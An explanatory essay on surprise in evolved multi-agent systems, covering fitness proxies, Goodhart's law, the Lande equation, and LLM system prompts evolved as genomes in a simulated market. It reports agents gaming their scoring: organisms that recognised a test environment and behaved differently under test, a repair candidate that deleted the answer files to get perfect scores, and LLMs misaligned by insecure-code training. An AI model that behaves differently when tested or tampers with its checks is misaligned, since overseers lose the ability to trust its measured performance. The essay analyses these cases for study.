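# Why Evolved Multi-Agent Behaviour Surprises Its Designers, and How Fitness Functions and Sensing Shape It

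## How behaviour is evolved, and what counts as a surprise

Artificial evolution is a method for producing robots, simulated creatures and programs that do a task well. A computer makes a population of candidates, tests each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. People choose the task and the scoring, but nobody writes the behaviour itself.

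In the 1950s, Alan Turing proposed using evolution to produce machines that could adapt and learn, because he thought they would be too hard for a person to design directly. Experiments in evolving autonomous robots began only in the early 1990s, according to Floreano and Keller (2010) in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution requires only replication, variation, and some variants doing better than others. Because it does not need DNA, it can run inside a computer.

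An *agent* is anything that receives inputs and chooses actions, such as a robot or a program. Its *controller* turns sensor readings into actions and is usually a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. The *genome* is the inherited description that specifies the controller. For a neural network, it is often the list of connection strengths, or weights, but it can also be text. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses a system prompt, the standing instruction that a language model receives before any task, as the genome. The *fitness function* is the rule for scoring agents or groups, and the scores determine which genomes the computer copies.

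### One run from start to finish

*On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it gives every setting of its experiment. The robots' task, based on leafcutter ants, is to get cylinders into a nest. The simulated arena has seven cylinders at one end, the "source", followed by a four-metre slope, a cache at the foot of the slope, and then the nest. Anything a robot drops on the slope slides down into the cache.

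Each robot has 21 inputs: seven infrared readings, eight from a laser range finder, four from ground sensors that report which area the robot is in (correctly only 85% of the time), one for the direction of a light, and one for whether the robot is carrying something. The inputs feed eight intermediate units, which feed two outputs that set forward speed and turning speed. That makes 21 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 184 connection weights, not counting any constant offsets.

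The run starts with 100 genomes full of random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Robots with such controllers do nothing sensible. Each genome gets one trial, four simulated minutes long, and then a score:

F = Σ H(object *m*, end of trial, nest), summed over all the objects,

where H is 1 if the object lies in the nest when the trial ends and 0 if it lies anywhere else. So the score is a count of delivered cylinders.

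The program then selects genomes for the next generation by drawing two at random, copying the better-scoring one, and repeating until it has a new population. The best genome is copied unchanged. In the other copies, each weight has a 2% chance of shifting by a small random amount, so a child differs from its parent in about four weights. Many experiments also mix the genomes of two parents (crossover), though this one did not. The new population then goes into the arena, and the cycle repeats 100 times.

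That is one *run*, which takes some 10,000 trials and about ten days of computing. A run starts from random numbers and proceeds by random changes, so a second run with the same settings can produce a different result. Leopardi and colleagues did three runs. For roughly the first 30 generations the robots did not score consistently, because merely getting nearer to the source adds nothing to the count. By the end the best genomes averaged five cylinders.

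The designers chose the fitness function, the sensors, the two motor commands, the arena, the length of a trial, the starting positions and the mutation rate. Nothing in the program specifies a route, a speed or a way of approaching a cylinder. Leopardi and colleagues left these open on purpose, using a score that measures success at the task without rewarding any particular way of achieving it.

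Evolution can settle on a specific behaviour that the fitness function leaves open. Floreano and Keller describe round, two-wheeled robots that evolved in a looping maze and could drive equally well in either direction. The fitness function did not specify a direction, but the best robots in every population drove in the same direction, at about half their top speed, because of their sensors.

Some systems have no explicit fitness function. Digital organisms can compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves most become common. Selection then depends on the rules the designer sets for the world.

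Programmers can be surprised by what their own programs do, even though they can read every instruction. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result from theoretical computer science that, for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. This shows only that surprise is possible, since many other programs are predictable. The paper's main evidence is a collection of 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, chosen from 90 submissions. In some, the fitness function rewarded something its author had not intended. In others, the agents exploited a bug. The rest either beat what the experimenter thought achievable or closely resembled something in nature. The collection shows that such cases occur across the whole field, but not how often an ordinary run produces one, because the organisers had asked for surprising stories.

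### Why several agents are harder to foresee than one

Suppose twenty robots share two patches of objects. The near patch yields 12 objects per trial and the far patch yields 8, and the robots at each patch split what they find there equally. If all twenty go to the near patch, each gets 0.6 of an object. A lone mutant that goes to the far patch gets all 8, so its genome spreads until twelve robots go near and eight go far, at which point each robot gets exactly one object. Whether it is better to go near or far therefore depends on how many of the other robots do each.

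Biologists call fitness frequency-dependent when a trait's success depends on how common it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the use of game theory in biology to this idea, because it brings a strategic element into evolution even though no organism is strategising. The International Society for Artificial Life's *Evolutionary Games* explains that the spread of such a trait can produce a population in which other variants do better, whereas selection without frequency dependence eventually spreads the best variant through the whole population. A designer who correctly works out the best behaviour for one agent may therefore still know very little about the population.

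A designer can solve the two-patch case on paper because it has only two strategies. There is no such list of strategies for a controller with 184 adjustable weights. The difficulty also arises without competition. Besides robots that did the whole job alone, Leopardi and colleagues evolved "droppers", which put cylinders on the slope, and "collectors", which carried them from the cache to the nest. They evolved each type with a single robot in the arena, arguing that the task required no close collaboration, and only tested them in pairs afterwards.

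Two of the collectors tied for the best solo score, but when each was paired with the best dropper, one made the strongest specialist team and the other made the weakest. The first swept the whole cache, while the second circled on one side of it and could miss cylinders that had spread elsewhere. A score for one agent cannot reveal this kind of difference in team performance. Robots that strayed to their partner's end of the arena also met sensor readings that had never come up during evolution, and behaved unexpectedly. Every specialist pair lost to a pair of generalists. The experiment is small, with three runs per type, and specialists might do better with a larger budget.

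Behaviour is also harder to predict when agents reason about each other. Gershenson (2024) points out in *Self-Organizing Systems* that markets are hard to predict because each participant acts on a guess about what the rest will do. Something similar can happen among evolving agents that make no guesses. In the predator and prey robots that Floreano and Keller describe, each side's changes kept undoing the other's, and no strategy lasted.

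### A test for surprise

"Surprise" is a loose word, and researchers have used their more common term, "emergence", even more loosely. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* that people in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems to study them, were applying the label to anything striking and then not bothering to explain it. They proposed a test with three clauses, modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also offers a procedure instead of a definition.

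The first is *design*, in which a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in a language called L1. The second is *observation*, in which an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's global behaviour in a language called L2. The third is *surprise*, which requires that L1 and L2 differ and that the causal link between the interactions described in L1 and the behaviour described in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who may well be the designer.

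Langton's ant passes the test because few people who read its rules would guess what it ends up doing. The ant moves over a grid of black and white cells. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. Those rules are all of L1. After a very large number of moves, the ant starts building a "highway", a repeating strip that extends in one direction forever. A robot with two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, fails the test even though nobody explicitly programmed it to follow walls, because anyone who knows the two behaviours can work out that it will.

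Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to evolved robots and concluded that they pass. Here L1 consists of sensor readings and motor actions, and L2 of phrases like "avoids obstacles" or "forages in a group". They also remark that designers usually write the fitness function in L2. I think this is the most useful observation in the paper's treatment of evolution.

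The designer states the goal in L2, as "cylinders in the nest", but mutation changes numbers in L1, and nobody writes down how to translate between the two.

Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, distinguish three grades of surprise: *unsurprise*, *unsurprising surprise*, which stays within well-defined bounds, and *surprising surprise*, which takes the observer completely aback. They illustrate the grades with invented stories, which clarify the terms but aren't evidence of how common each grade is.

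The 2001 paper illustrates unsurprise with an engineer who lays a painted track for a mail cart in an office building and can work out from the geometry where the cart will go. The company president then wants a robot to clear litter from the research offices at night, and this time the engineer evolves one. In tests it picks up 72% of the items, and the president is ready to pay for it. But the engineer cannot fully explain the robot's odd trajectories in terms of sensors and motors, and if the offices change, the only remedy is to evolve the robot again on site. This is unsurprising surprise, because the engineer expected the robot to work and also expected not to understand it.

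The third grade of surprise is usually unwelcome in engineering. In the earlier paper, a face scanner recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall, because the lighting is different. A flocking experiment would also belong in this grade if its agents did something bewildering, perhaps without flocking at all.

The garbage robot shows that the test is ambiguous, because the robot's behaviour is hard to explain but its score disappointed nobody. Lehman and colleagues define surprise differently, as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. By that definition, the 72% is a surprise only if the engineer had predicted some other figure. Failing to explain a behaviour and failing to predict it often go together, but either can happen without the other. For evolved agents, a failure to predict is more informative, provided that the person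 making the prediction knew the rules, as the test requires.

### Whose surprise is it?

Gershenson objects that if emergence requires an observer to be surprised, it becomes "a measure of our ignorance" and shrinks whenever someone learns how the system works. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* calls the surprise condition highly controversial and says the disagreement is about whether the observer counts as part of the system.

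Ronald and colleagues had conceded much of this at the start. One of their cases is a flock of simulated birds, in which each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their heading and stays near them. In 1987 the flocking was a clear case of emergence. They wrote that by 1999 one could argue that the same flocking no longer passed the test, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar. *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"* (Sipper, 2013) later restated the test unchanged and placed it under the "epistemological" approach, which concerns what observers know.

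They reply that the criterion is how quickly the surprise fades, that is, how hard the observer must work to get from the local rules to the global behaviour. A passing feeling of amazement doesn't count, because people are easy to surprise. This is a decent answer, since a derivation can be hard for everybody, and we then learn something about the system from its difficulty. But they offer no measure of the difficulty, and their treatment of the birds fits poorly with this criterion, because an observer can get used to flocking without being able to derive it from the three rules.

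Others define emergence without reference to the observer's surprise. Gershenson describes it as information that is present at one scale and absent at another. For example, you can't tell from a single carbon atom whether it is part of graphite or diamond. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, grants that surprise often reflects where someone stopped asking questions, but holds that emergent behaviour can have measurable signatures, such as information flow or causal strength. These proposals suit a physicist who wants to know whether a large-scale pattern is real, but they don't help much when a designer gets an unexpected result, because they don't measure what the designer expected.

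Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, by contrast, make the observer explicit. Their example is six evenly spaced agents moving round a circle at constant speed. The agents might be parts of one rigid turning object, which involves no emergence, or separate objects that the same outside force carries round, which is emergence only in a nominal sense. They might also be robots with a one-bit sensor that turn hard one way when they see another robot and hard the other way when they don't, or agents running a controller designed specifically to form circles. Vega and Nowzari class both of the last two cases as "weak" emergence, where interactions among the agents produce the pattern, but call only the one-bit robots a swarm. The recorded positions are the same in all four cases. They conclude that a classification makes sense only relative to a stated body of knowledge.

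The example supports a narrower claim than "emergence is subjective", namely that observers have different information. The four circles differ internally, and two observers who both opened up the robots would presumably agree about which was which. The designer of an evolved population, though, already has every weight stored in a file. The designer lacks a way to work out the behaviour from the weights or, at an earlier stage, the weights from the fitness function.

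Anyone reporting a surprise therefore needs to state who expected what, and based on what knowledge. Ronald and colleagues suggest this when they consider adding "expectations" to the design clause, so that experimenters would write them down before seeing the results. Few people do this, and expectations recalled afterwards are unreliable because outcomes tend to look obvious once they are known.

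Once designers have written down what they expect, they can look for the source of a surprise in five main places in the evolutionary loop. The fitness function may reward something other than what its designer wanted. Credit for a success may go to individuals, relatives or whole groups, and the resulting behaviour differs in each case. The sensors may leave an agent unable to distinguish two situations, or supply a cue that nobody had considered. The other agents may also be evolving, so that a behaviour that worked twenty generations ago now fails. The population may settle on the first passable solution it finds and fail to reach a better one a few mutations away.

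## When the fitness function rewards something other than what was meant

A computer must be able to calculate a fitness function, and no formula measures "walks well". A designer who wants a walking creature therefore picks a *proxy*, a number that usually goes with walking, such as distance covered. Selection acts on every body and controller that mutation can produce, and some of these may cover ground without walking. The designer can overlook them by imagining only walkers, among which the better ones do cover more ground. Even if only a few creatures in the first random population move without walking, their descendants may make up the whole population after twenty generations of copying the top scorers.

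Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call it proxy failure and give the example of schools, where teachers may teach to the test once test scores become the target, making the scores a worse measure of the quality of the education. They find similar patterns in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology, and ask whether a single mechanism lies behind them all. In artificial evolution, this can happen without the agents knowing what is being measured, as teachers do, because selection copies the high scorers either way.

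### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks, whose bodies and controllers could both mutate. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims scored the creatures on land by their average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

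Geometry explains why falling over scored well. When a rigid pole of height *h* topples about its foot, its midpoint moves sideways by *h*/2, so a pole twice as tall travels twice as far. Every mutation that adds a little height therefore raises the score immediately, whereas walking scores little until several joints push in the right order. The program measured speed correctly, but Sims had assumed that a creature could only gain speed by moving itself along. The fix was to let each creature settle from its starting posture before the program began to count motion.

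Fixing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started out lowest, which a motionless tower cannot raise. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better. These were long poles with a heavy "head" of blocks on top, which kicked off, tipped over head first, and swung their foot high into the air without jumping. The high scores looked like success, so Krcah discovered this only by watching the creatures.

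Lehman and colleagues argue that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the intended outcome. Both of these cases fit that claim, but it does not necessarily hold in general. Whether a loophole is simpler depends on which solutions lie within a few mutations of the starting population, and a designer can sometimes block the easy loopholes.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

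Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves inside a computer, cope with harmful mutations. An organism that performs certain calculations on the numbers it receives runs faster, and so copies itself faster. To keep faster copying from confusing the results, Ofria had the system delete any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment.

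Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to do the rewarded calculations only some of the time. One that did them half the time had an even chance of getting through. Ofria finally tracked replication rates down each line of descent in the main environment and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

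Lehman and colleagues compare the behaviour to "playing dead" in front of a predator, but the process required no deception in the ordinary sense. Ofria used speed in the test as a proxy for speed in the main environment, which was what he cared about. The test deleted fast mutants unless they looked slow during it, so it selected for any heritable difference between behaviour under test and behaviour outside it.

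The story has changed a little over the years. Discover (2005) reported that the organisms stopped processing numbers once they recognised the test. Ellefsen and Clune (2015), who later helped to write the collection, said that the organisms gave wrong answers to the test's logic problems. In the collection, the organisms stopped replicating. In all three versions they responded to the test's fixed inputs, which is the point that matters here. Finding out exactly what they did would require the original records.

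### Scores that depend on other agents

When several agents compete, evolution can exploit a loophole in an opponent's program. Students in a 1997 artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. Most programs searched through possible moves, but one used an evolved neural network whose move encoding happened to allow coordinates extremely far from the centre. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because their opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

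Winning is a very direct measure of playing strength, but it failed as one here because of how the other students had stored the board. A designer could have carefully read the scoring rule and the evolved player's code and still missed this. The move would have been worthless against an opponent that stored only a list of occupied squares.

One agent can also spoil the fitness measurement for the whole population. In an experiment on automatic program repair, also in the collection, the fitness function compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and with nothing to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. The deletion also stopped the search for a repair, because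 selection cannot favour better candidates when all the scores are the same.

### How much anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, so their collection can show that a certain kind of failure happens but not how often. Nobody counted the runs that went as intended, such as those in which the creatures learned to walk, so the 90 submissions could have come from a thousand runs or ten million.

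Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the number and variety of the cases that surprise is common. They may well be right. Journals under-report these failures because researchers usually publish the experiment that finally worked and leave out the fitness functions they had to repair on the way. But a call for good stories over-represents the failures, and no one knows the size of either bias. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often evolution surprises them, which would at least help estimate the frequency, though it would still depend on people's memories.

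The anecdotes also lack comparison runs. This hardly matters for the falling creatures, since anyone can see from the video why a falling tower scores well. It matters much more when a population's average behaviour shifts gradually, because chance or biased mutation can also cause such a shift.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on a shift of this kind. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, which served as genomes. In each round, every agent had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The experimenters switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so any working had to appear in the answer itself.

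Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it was fined 500 for a wrong answer and could write at any length. In the token market, it paid one unit for every token it produced (a token is a word or a piece of a word), but nothing for being wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

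The two markets were about equally harsh at first. A correct answer in the accuracy market earned 100 and a wrong one lost 400, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37%, the average agent lost 215 a round. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and the average agent started at 309, so it lost 209 a round. An agent with average results would go bankrupt in its fifth round in either market.

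Pilgrim and colleagues did ten runs of each market and ten of a neutral condition, described below. Each set of ten used the same arithmetic problems.

| Condition | What decided survival | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | a charge for each token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
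| Neutral | chance | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Agents became accurate when rewarded for accuracy and brief when rewarded for brevity, as expected. But in the token market, which rewarded brevity, accuracy also collapsed, even though correctness had no effect on rewards. No token-market run ended with higher accuracy than any of the runs that rewarded accuracy.

The genomes are text, so people can read what evolved, which is rarely possible with a neural network's weights. Prompts from the accuracy market contain instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those from the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. The average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, so bankruptcies continued, averaging about two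 a round over the whole run.

The agents could not have been strategising, or economising to avoid a charge, because nobody told them that a market existed, what it paid for, or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback on their answers and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had none of this information either. The payment rule could affect the agents' behaviour only through which prompts the program removed and which it copied.

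### What the neutral runs add

The prompts could also have changed because of the language model that rewrote them. A model that rewrites a prompt repeatedly may tend to make the same kinds of edits, such as adding instructions to be careful, which could make prompts more elaborate under any payment rule or none. In the neutral condition, the agents did the same arithmetic, but there were no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Prompts were still inherited and mutated, but success no longer affected which ones were copied.

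Average accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67%. On its own, this change has a p-value of 0.039, meaning that chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about 4% of the time. But Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve such tests, which made it much more likely that at least one would give a low p-value by chance. After they corrected for this, the value was 0.117, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they don't count the rise as significant. They also say they cannot rule out some bias in the rewriting. There were only ten runs, and token use rose as well.

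The possible bias weakens the evidence from the accuracy market but strengthens the evidence from the token market. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market and by 29 in the neutral runs, so if the drift is real, rewriting alone might account for about half of the improvement. In the token market, accuracy moved against the drift, falling from 37% to 10%. The neutral runs ended at 67%, so the fall may understate the market's effect. The collapse is therefore the firmer of the two results, and also the less expected.

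Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The exception is the increase in token use in the accuracy market, where the final average of 443 was not reliably higher than the neutral runs' 383. Without the neutral runs, a comparison that anecdotes lack, the increase would have looked like another effect of the market.

The experiment is narrow. It used one model and one type of problem, and a pilot study helped to set the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents did not talk or trade, and affected one another only by competing to be copied. The token market also put no price on accuracy, an arrangement few customers of an arithmetic service would knowingly accept. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that most real systems charge for or limit tokens, and that in some fields people cannot or do not check the answers.

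### Why an unpriced trait moved

The falling creatures scored well by doing something other than the task, whereas the silent calculators used fewer tokens, as the token market rewarded them for doing. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, so a prompt that forbade writing them out saved tokens but reduced accuracy.

Biologists have a standard equation for this. Walsh (2018), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, calls it the Lande equation, after the biologist Russell Lande:

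change in trait means = **G** × **β**

**β**, the selection gradient, is a list with one number for each trait. The number gives the change in relative fitness when that trait alone increases by one unit and the other traits stay fixed. **G** is a square table that describes inheritance. Its diagonal holds each trait's genetic variance, the part of the variation that parents pass on to their offspring. The other entries hold genetic covariances, which are positive if genes that raise one trait also tend to raise the other. With two traits the equation becomes:

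change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose that trait 1 is token use and trait 2 is accuracy, each scaled to have a genetic variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. The selection gradient is −0.5 for token use and 0 for accuracy (β₂ = 0). Token use changes by 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, and accuracy changes by 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. Accuracy falls four-fifths as much as token use, even though there is no direct selection on it.

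With the same numbers, the designer must reward accuracy with a gradient of 0.4 to hold it steady, since 0.8 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.4 = 0. That reward also raises token use, so the change in token use shrinks from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.18, and nearly two-thirds of the saving disappears. Walsh gives a more extreme example, in which two traits are so tightly linked that selection to raise one and lower the other changes neither. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens as a follow-up.

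A trait can even change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes a population of Darwin's finches in which only 15% of 634 measured birds survived from 1976 to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds and deeper bills, and weakly favoured shorter bills. Yet average bill length rose from 10.63 to 10.95 in the next generation, because bill length is largely inherited together with weight and bill depth.

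Overlapping genes can tie traits together in digital organisms too. In one experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection, organisms could release a molecule that helped all their neighbours. The researchers kept the penalty for releasing it low until the habit had evolved, then raised it. Most populations soon stopped producing the molecule, but some continued every time the researchers repeated this second stage. In those populations, the genes for the molecule often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that stopped production was likely to cripple the organism. A designer who considered only the penalties and benefits would have expected the cooperation to vanish.

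### What the measured correlation leaves out

Across all 1,751 agents in the market experiment, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82. This correlation describes expressed traits, meaning what the agents did, so it is a different quantity from the 0.8 in the worked example. **G** describes what the agents' prompts would pass on. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) begins with the same distinction. Selection acts on expressed traits whatever their genetic basis, but the change in the next generation depends on genetic variation.

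Chance could produce a correlation between answer length and correctness even if the prompts played no part. Suppose all the prompts were equally good, and the model sometimes happened to write out more steps and so got more answers right. Longer answers would still be correct more often, but copying the briefest agents' prompts would change nothing, because those agents were brief by luck. Walsh warns that a correlation between expressed traits doesn't even establish the direction of the response to selection. If selection on one trait shifts a second trait among the chosen parents, the second trait may rise, fall or stay the same among their offspring.

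Breeders estimate a genetic covariance by comparing one trait in parents with the other trait in their offspring. Pilgrim and colleagues traced which prompt descended from which, so the same comparison should be possible for their agents, but they report no estimate of **G**. Their evidence that the link is heritable is indirect. Accuracy kept falling as prompts replaced one another, even though the market didn't reward or punish accuracy, and the neutral runs give no sign that rewriting alone would have lowered it. The equation has no term for bias from rewriting, so anyone using it to predict these agents would have to add one.

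Pilgrim and colleagues chose this pair of traits because researchers already knew that language models do better at mathematics when they write out their reasoning. They also picked a problem hard enough that accuracy could rise or fall. The experiment therefore shows how selection can shift a trait that the fitness function leaves out, but not that designers would fail to anticipate the shift. A designer who knew about the link could have predicted that accuracy would fall, if not by how much.

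Most designers won't have that knowledge for every trait they care about. A table for ten traits contains 45 separate covariances. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a link that would have been much harder to guess. Other researchers trained language models on insecure code, and the models became misaligned in ways unrelated to code. This training used examples, with no population or copying of the fittest, so the result can't be used to estimate what selection would do. But a designer listing the traits likely to change along with coding style would probably have left out misalignment.

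## Same robots, different fitness functions

The market experiment changed a payment rule without changing the agents. Kaiser, Potten and Hamann (2023), in *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception*, did much the same with a simulated robot swarm by changing the fitness function. Twenty robots move around a two-metre-square floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on which colour covers more of it.

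Most of a robot's routine is hand-written. The robot drives around at random and holds an opinion, black or white. It samples the floor for ten seconds on average, then broadcasts its opinion to robots within 70 cm, for longer if the floor matched that opinion. It then listens for three seconds and updates its opinion. Only the update rule is evolved. It is a small neural network that outputs the new opinion from four inputs: the share of neighbours' opinions that are white, the number of messages received, the colour under the robot, and the robot's current opinion.

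Difficulty is the area of the rarer colour divided by the area of the more common one. At a difficulty of 0.25, one colour covers 20% of the floor and the other covers 80%. At 0.52, the split is about 34% to 66%.

The first fitness function rewards correct opinions:

F_task = (robots with the correct opinion at the last time step) / 20

The second ignores opinions. Each robot gets an additional network that guesses what three of its readings (neighbours' opinions, number of messages, floor colour) will be at its next update. With every reading scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is the average accuracy of the guesses:

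F_pred = (1 / (R × I)) Σ (1 − |predicted reading − actual reading|)

The sum runs over every robot, update and sensor, *R* is the number of sensors (three), and *I* is the total number of updates in the swarm. The third function is a hybrid:

F_hybrid = ((1 − F_task) / 2 + F_task) × F_pred

The bracketed term equals 1 when every robot is right and ½ when every robot is wrong, so a swarm that agrees on the wrong colour loses half its prediction score.

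Each genome went through six trials, one on each of three floor patterns and one on each pattern with the colours swapped. Its fitness was its worst score of the six. Kaiser and colleagues did ten runs per fitness function at each difficulty, but tested prediction alone only at 0.52. The table gives medians over the best genome from each run.

| Function | Difficulty | Fitness | Trials ending in correct agreement | Time to agreement |
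|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct opinions | 0.25 | 1.0 | 100% | 54.1 s |
| Correct opinions | 0.52 | 1.0 | 100% | 90.7 s |
| Prediction only | 0.52 | 0.81 | 50% | 41.1 s |
| Hybrid | 0.25 | 0.88 | 100% | 56.7 s |
| Hybrid | 0.52 | 0.77 | 100% | 83.7 s |

Some failures on the harder floor don't show in the medians. Three of the ten best genomes evolved for correct opinions got at least one of their six trials wrong, and two of the ten hybrids never reached agreement.

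The swarms rewarded for prediction agreed every time, and faster than any others, but the best genome in each run made every robot choose the same colour whatever the floor looked like, black in some runs and white in the rest. Half the trials came out right because half the floors were mostly black. With every robot holding the same fixed opinion, the neighbours' opinions were trivial to predict, and the message count was easy to predict because it was nearly always at its maximum. Only the floor colour was still hard to predict. A robot that predicted the first two perfectly and always guessed ½ for the floor would be off by ½ each time and score (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83, close to the 0.81 that evolution reached.

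The hybrid fitness function's penalty was enough to rule out a fixed opinion. A swarm with a fixed opinion and a prediction score of 0.81 would keep only about 0.41 on the floors where it was wrong, and only its worst trial counts. The hybrid swarms that did use the floor scored 0.77, which would lose to the fixed opinion's 0.81 under prediction alone.

Kaiser and colleagues had written down their expectation that rewarding prediction might speed up decisions, because a unanimous swarm is easy to predict. Having this expectation on record makes the study a better test than most. They were right about the unanimity, but the prediction fitness function didn't connect the robots' opinions to the floor. The hybrid function did, yet its prediction reward didn't make decisions faster. In a further 1,000 trials per controller at difficulty 0.82, harder than any floor used during evolution, swarms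 with genomes evolved for correct opinions on the easy floor agreed on the right colour in 86% of trials, compared with 62% for hybrids evolved on the same floor.

The comparison is imperfect because the prediction-only runs lasted 300 generations and the others 600. But more time would probably not have helped, since selection did not favour abandoning a fixed opinion.

### Rewarding nothing but prediction

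*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2022) brings together the line of work that the prediction score comes from. "Surprise" here means a robot's prediction error, not the designer's surprise. Kaiser and Hamann wanted a fitness function that doesn't specify a task, because task-specific functions often have side effects. A lone agent rewarded for low prediction error could do well by finding a dark, unchanging room and staying there. They hoped that a swarm would be more active, because each robot changes what the others sense.

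Every robot has two networks, an *actor* that drives and a *predictor* that predicts the next sensor readings. Fitness depends only on the accuracy of the predictions, but one genome holds both networks, so the program copies them together. Suppose one actor drives straight across an arena full of boxes and other robots, and its readings change too erratically for a small predictor to predict accurately. Another actor runs one wheel slightly faster than the other, so the robot circles tightly on a patch it has already cleared. Its proximity sensors read zero, its floor sensors give a constant value, and nothing presses on its bumper, so a predictor that always outputs the same few constants is nearly always right. The second genome gets copied, and its way of driving spreads along with its predictor.

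Kaiser and Hamann tried this with four simulated robots among small wooden boxes. In two versions of the arena, with 20 runs in each, the median best prediction score was at least 0.97, while randomly generated pairs of networks scored at most 0.58. Most of the evolved robots drove in circles. Some reversed until a built-in safety routine stopped them, and others pushed boxes around.

They then evolved the behaviour on four real robots, in five runs of about 65 minutes each. One run ended early because of connection errors. Of the other four, three produced circling and one produced reversing, with a median best score of 0.91.

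Most of the random controllers in the simulated box arena also drove in circles, so the reward may not have caused the circling. Any network that gives the two wheels steady but unequal speeds will do this. Selection certainly improved the predictions, but its effect on the driving in this arena is less clear. Random and evolved controllers differed more in a simulation with ten robots and no boxes, where the random ones behaved in more varied ways and the evolved ones mostly stood still or turned on the spot.

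The same fitness function gave very different results in a simpler world. 100 agents moved on a square grid whose edges wrapped round, and each sensed whether 14 nearby cells were occupied. An agent could turn or step forward, but not into an occupied cell. Kaiser and Hamann did 50 runs at each grid size, with sides from 11 to 30 cells. The agents clumped on crowded grids, and more often spread out or formed pairs and lines on emptier ones. A line holds together because every agent keeps trying to step into the agent ahead, and the two at the ends face inwards. The 16 × 16 grid produced seven of the nine patterns that Kaiser and Hamann could classify.

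The baseline score depends on how densely the agents are packed. With 100 agents scattered at random on a 29 × 29 grid, a predictor that always answered "empty" would score about 0.88, while the evolved median was 0.93. On the 15 × 15 grid, the same predictor would score only 0.56, while the evolved median was 0.71. The sparse swarms scored higher, but the crowded ones improved more on the baseline.

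### Multiplying scores together

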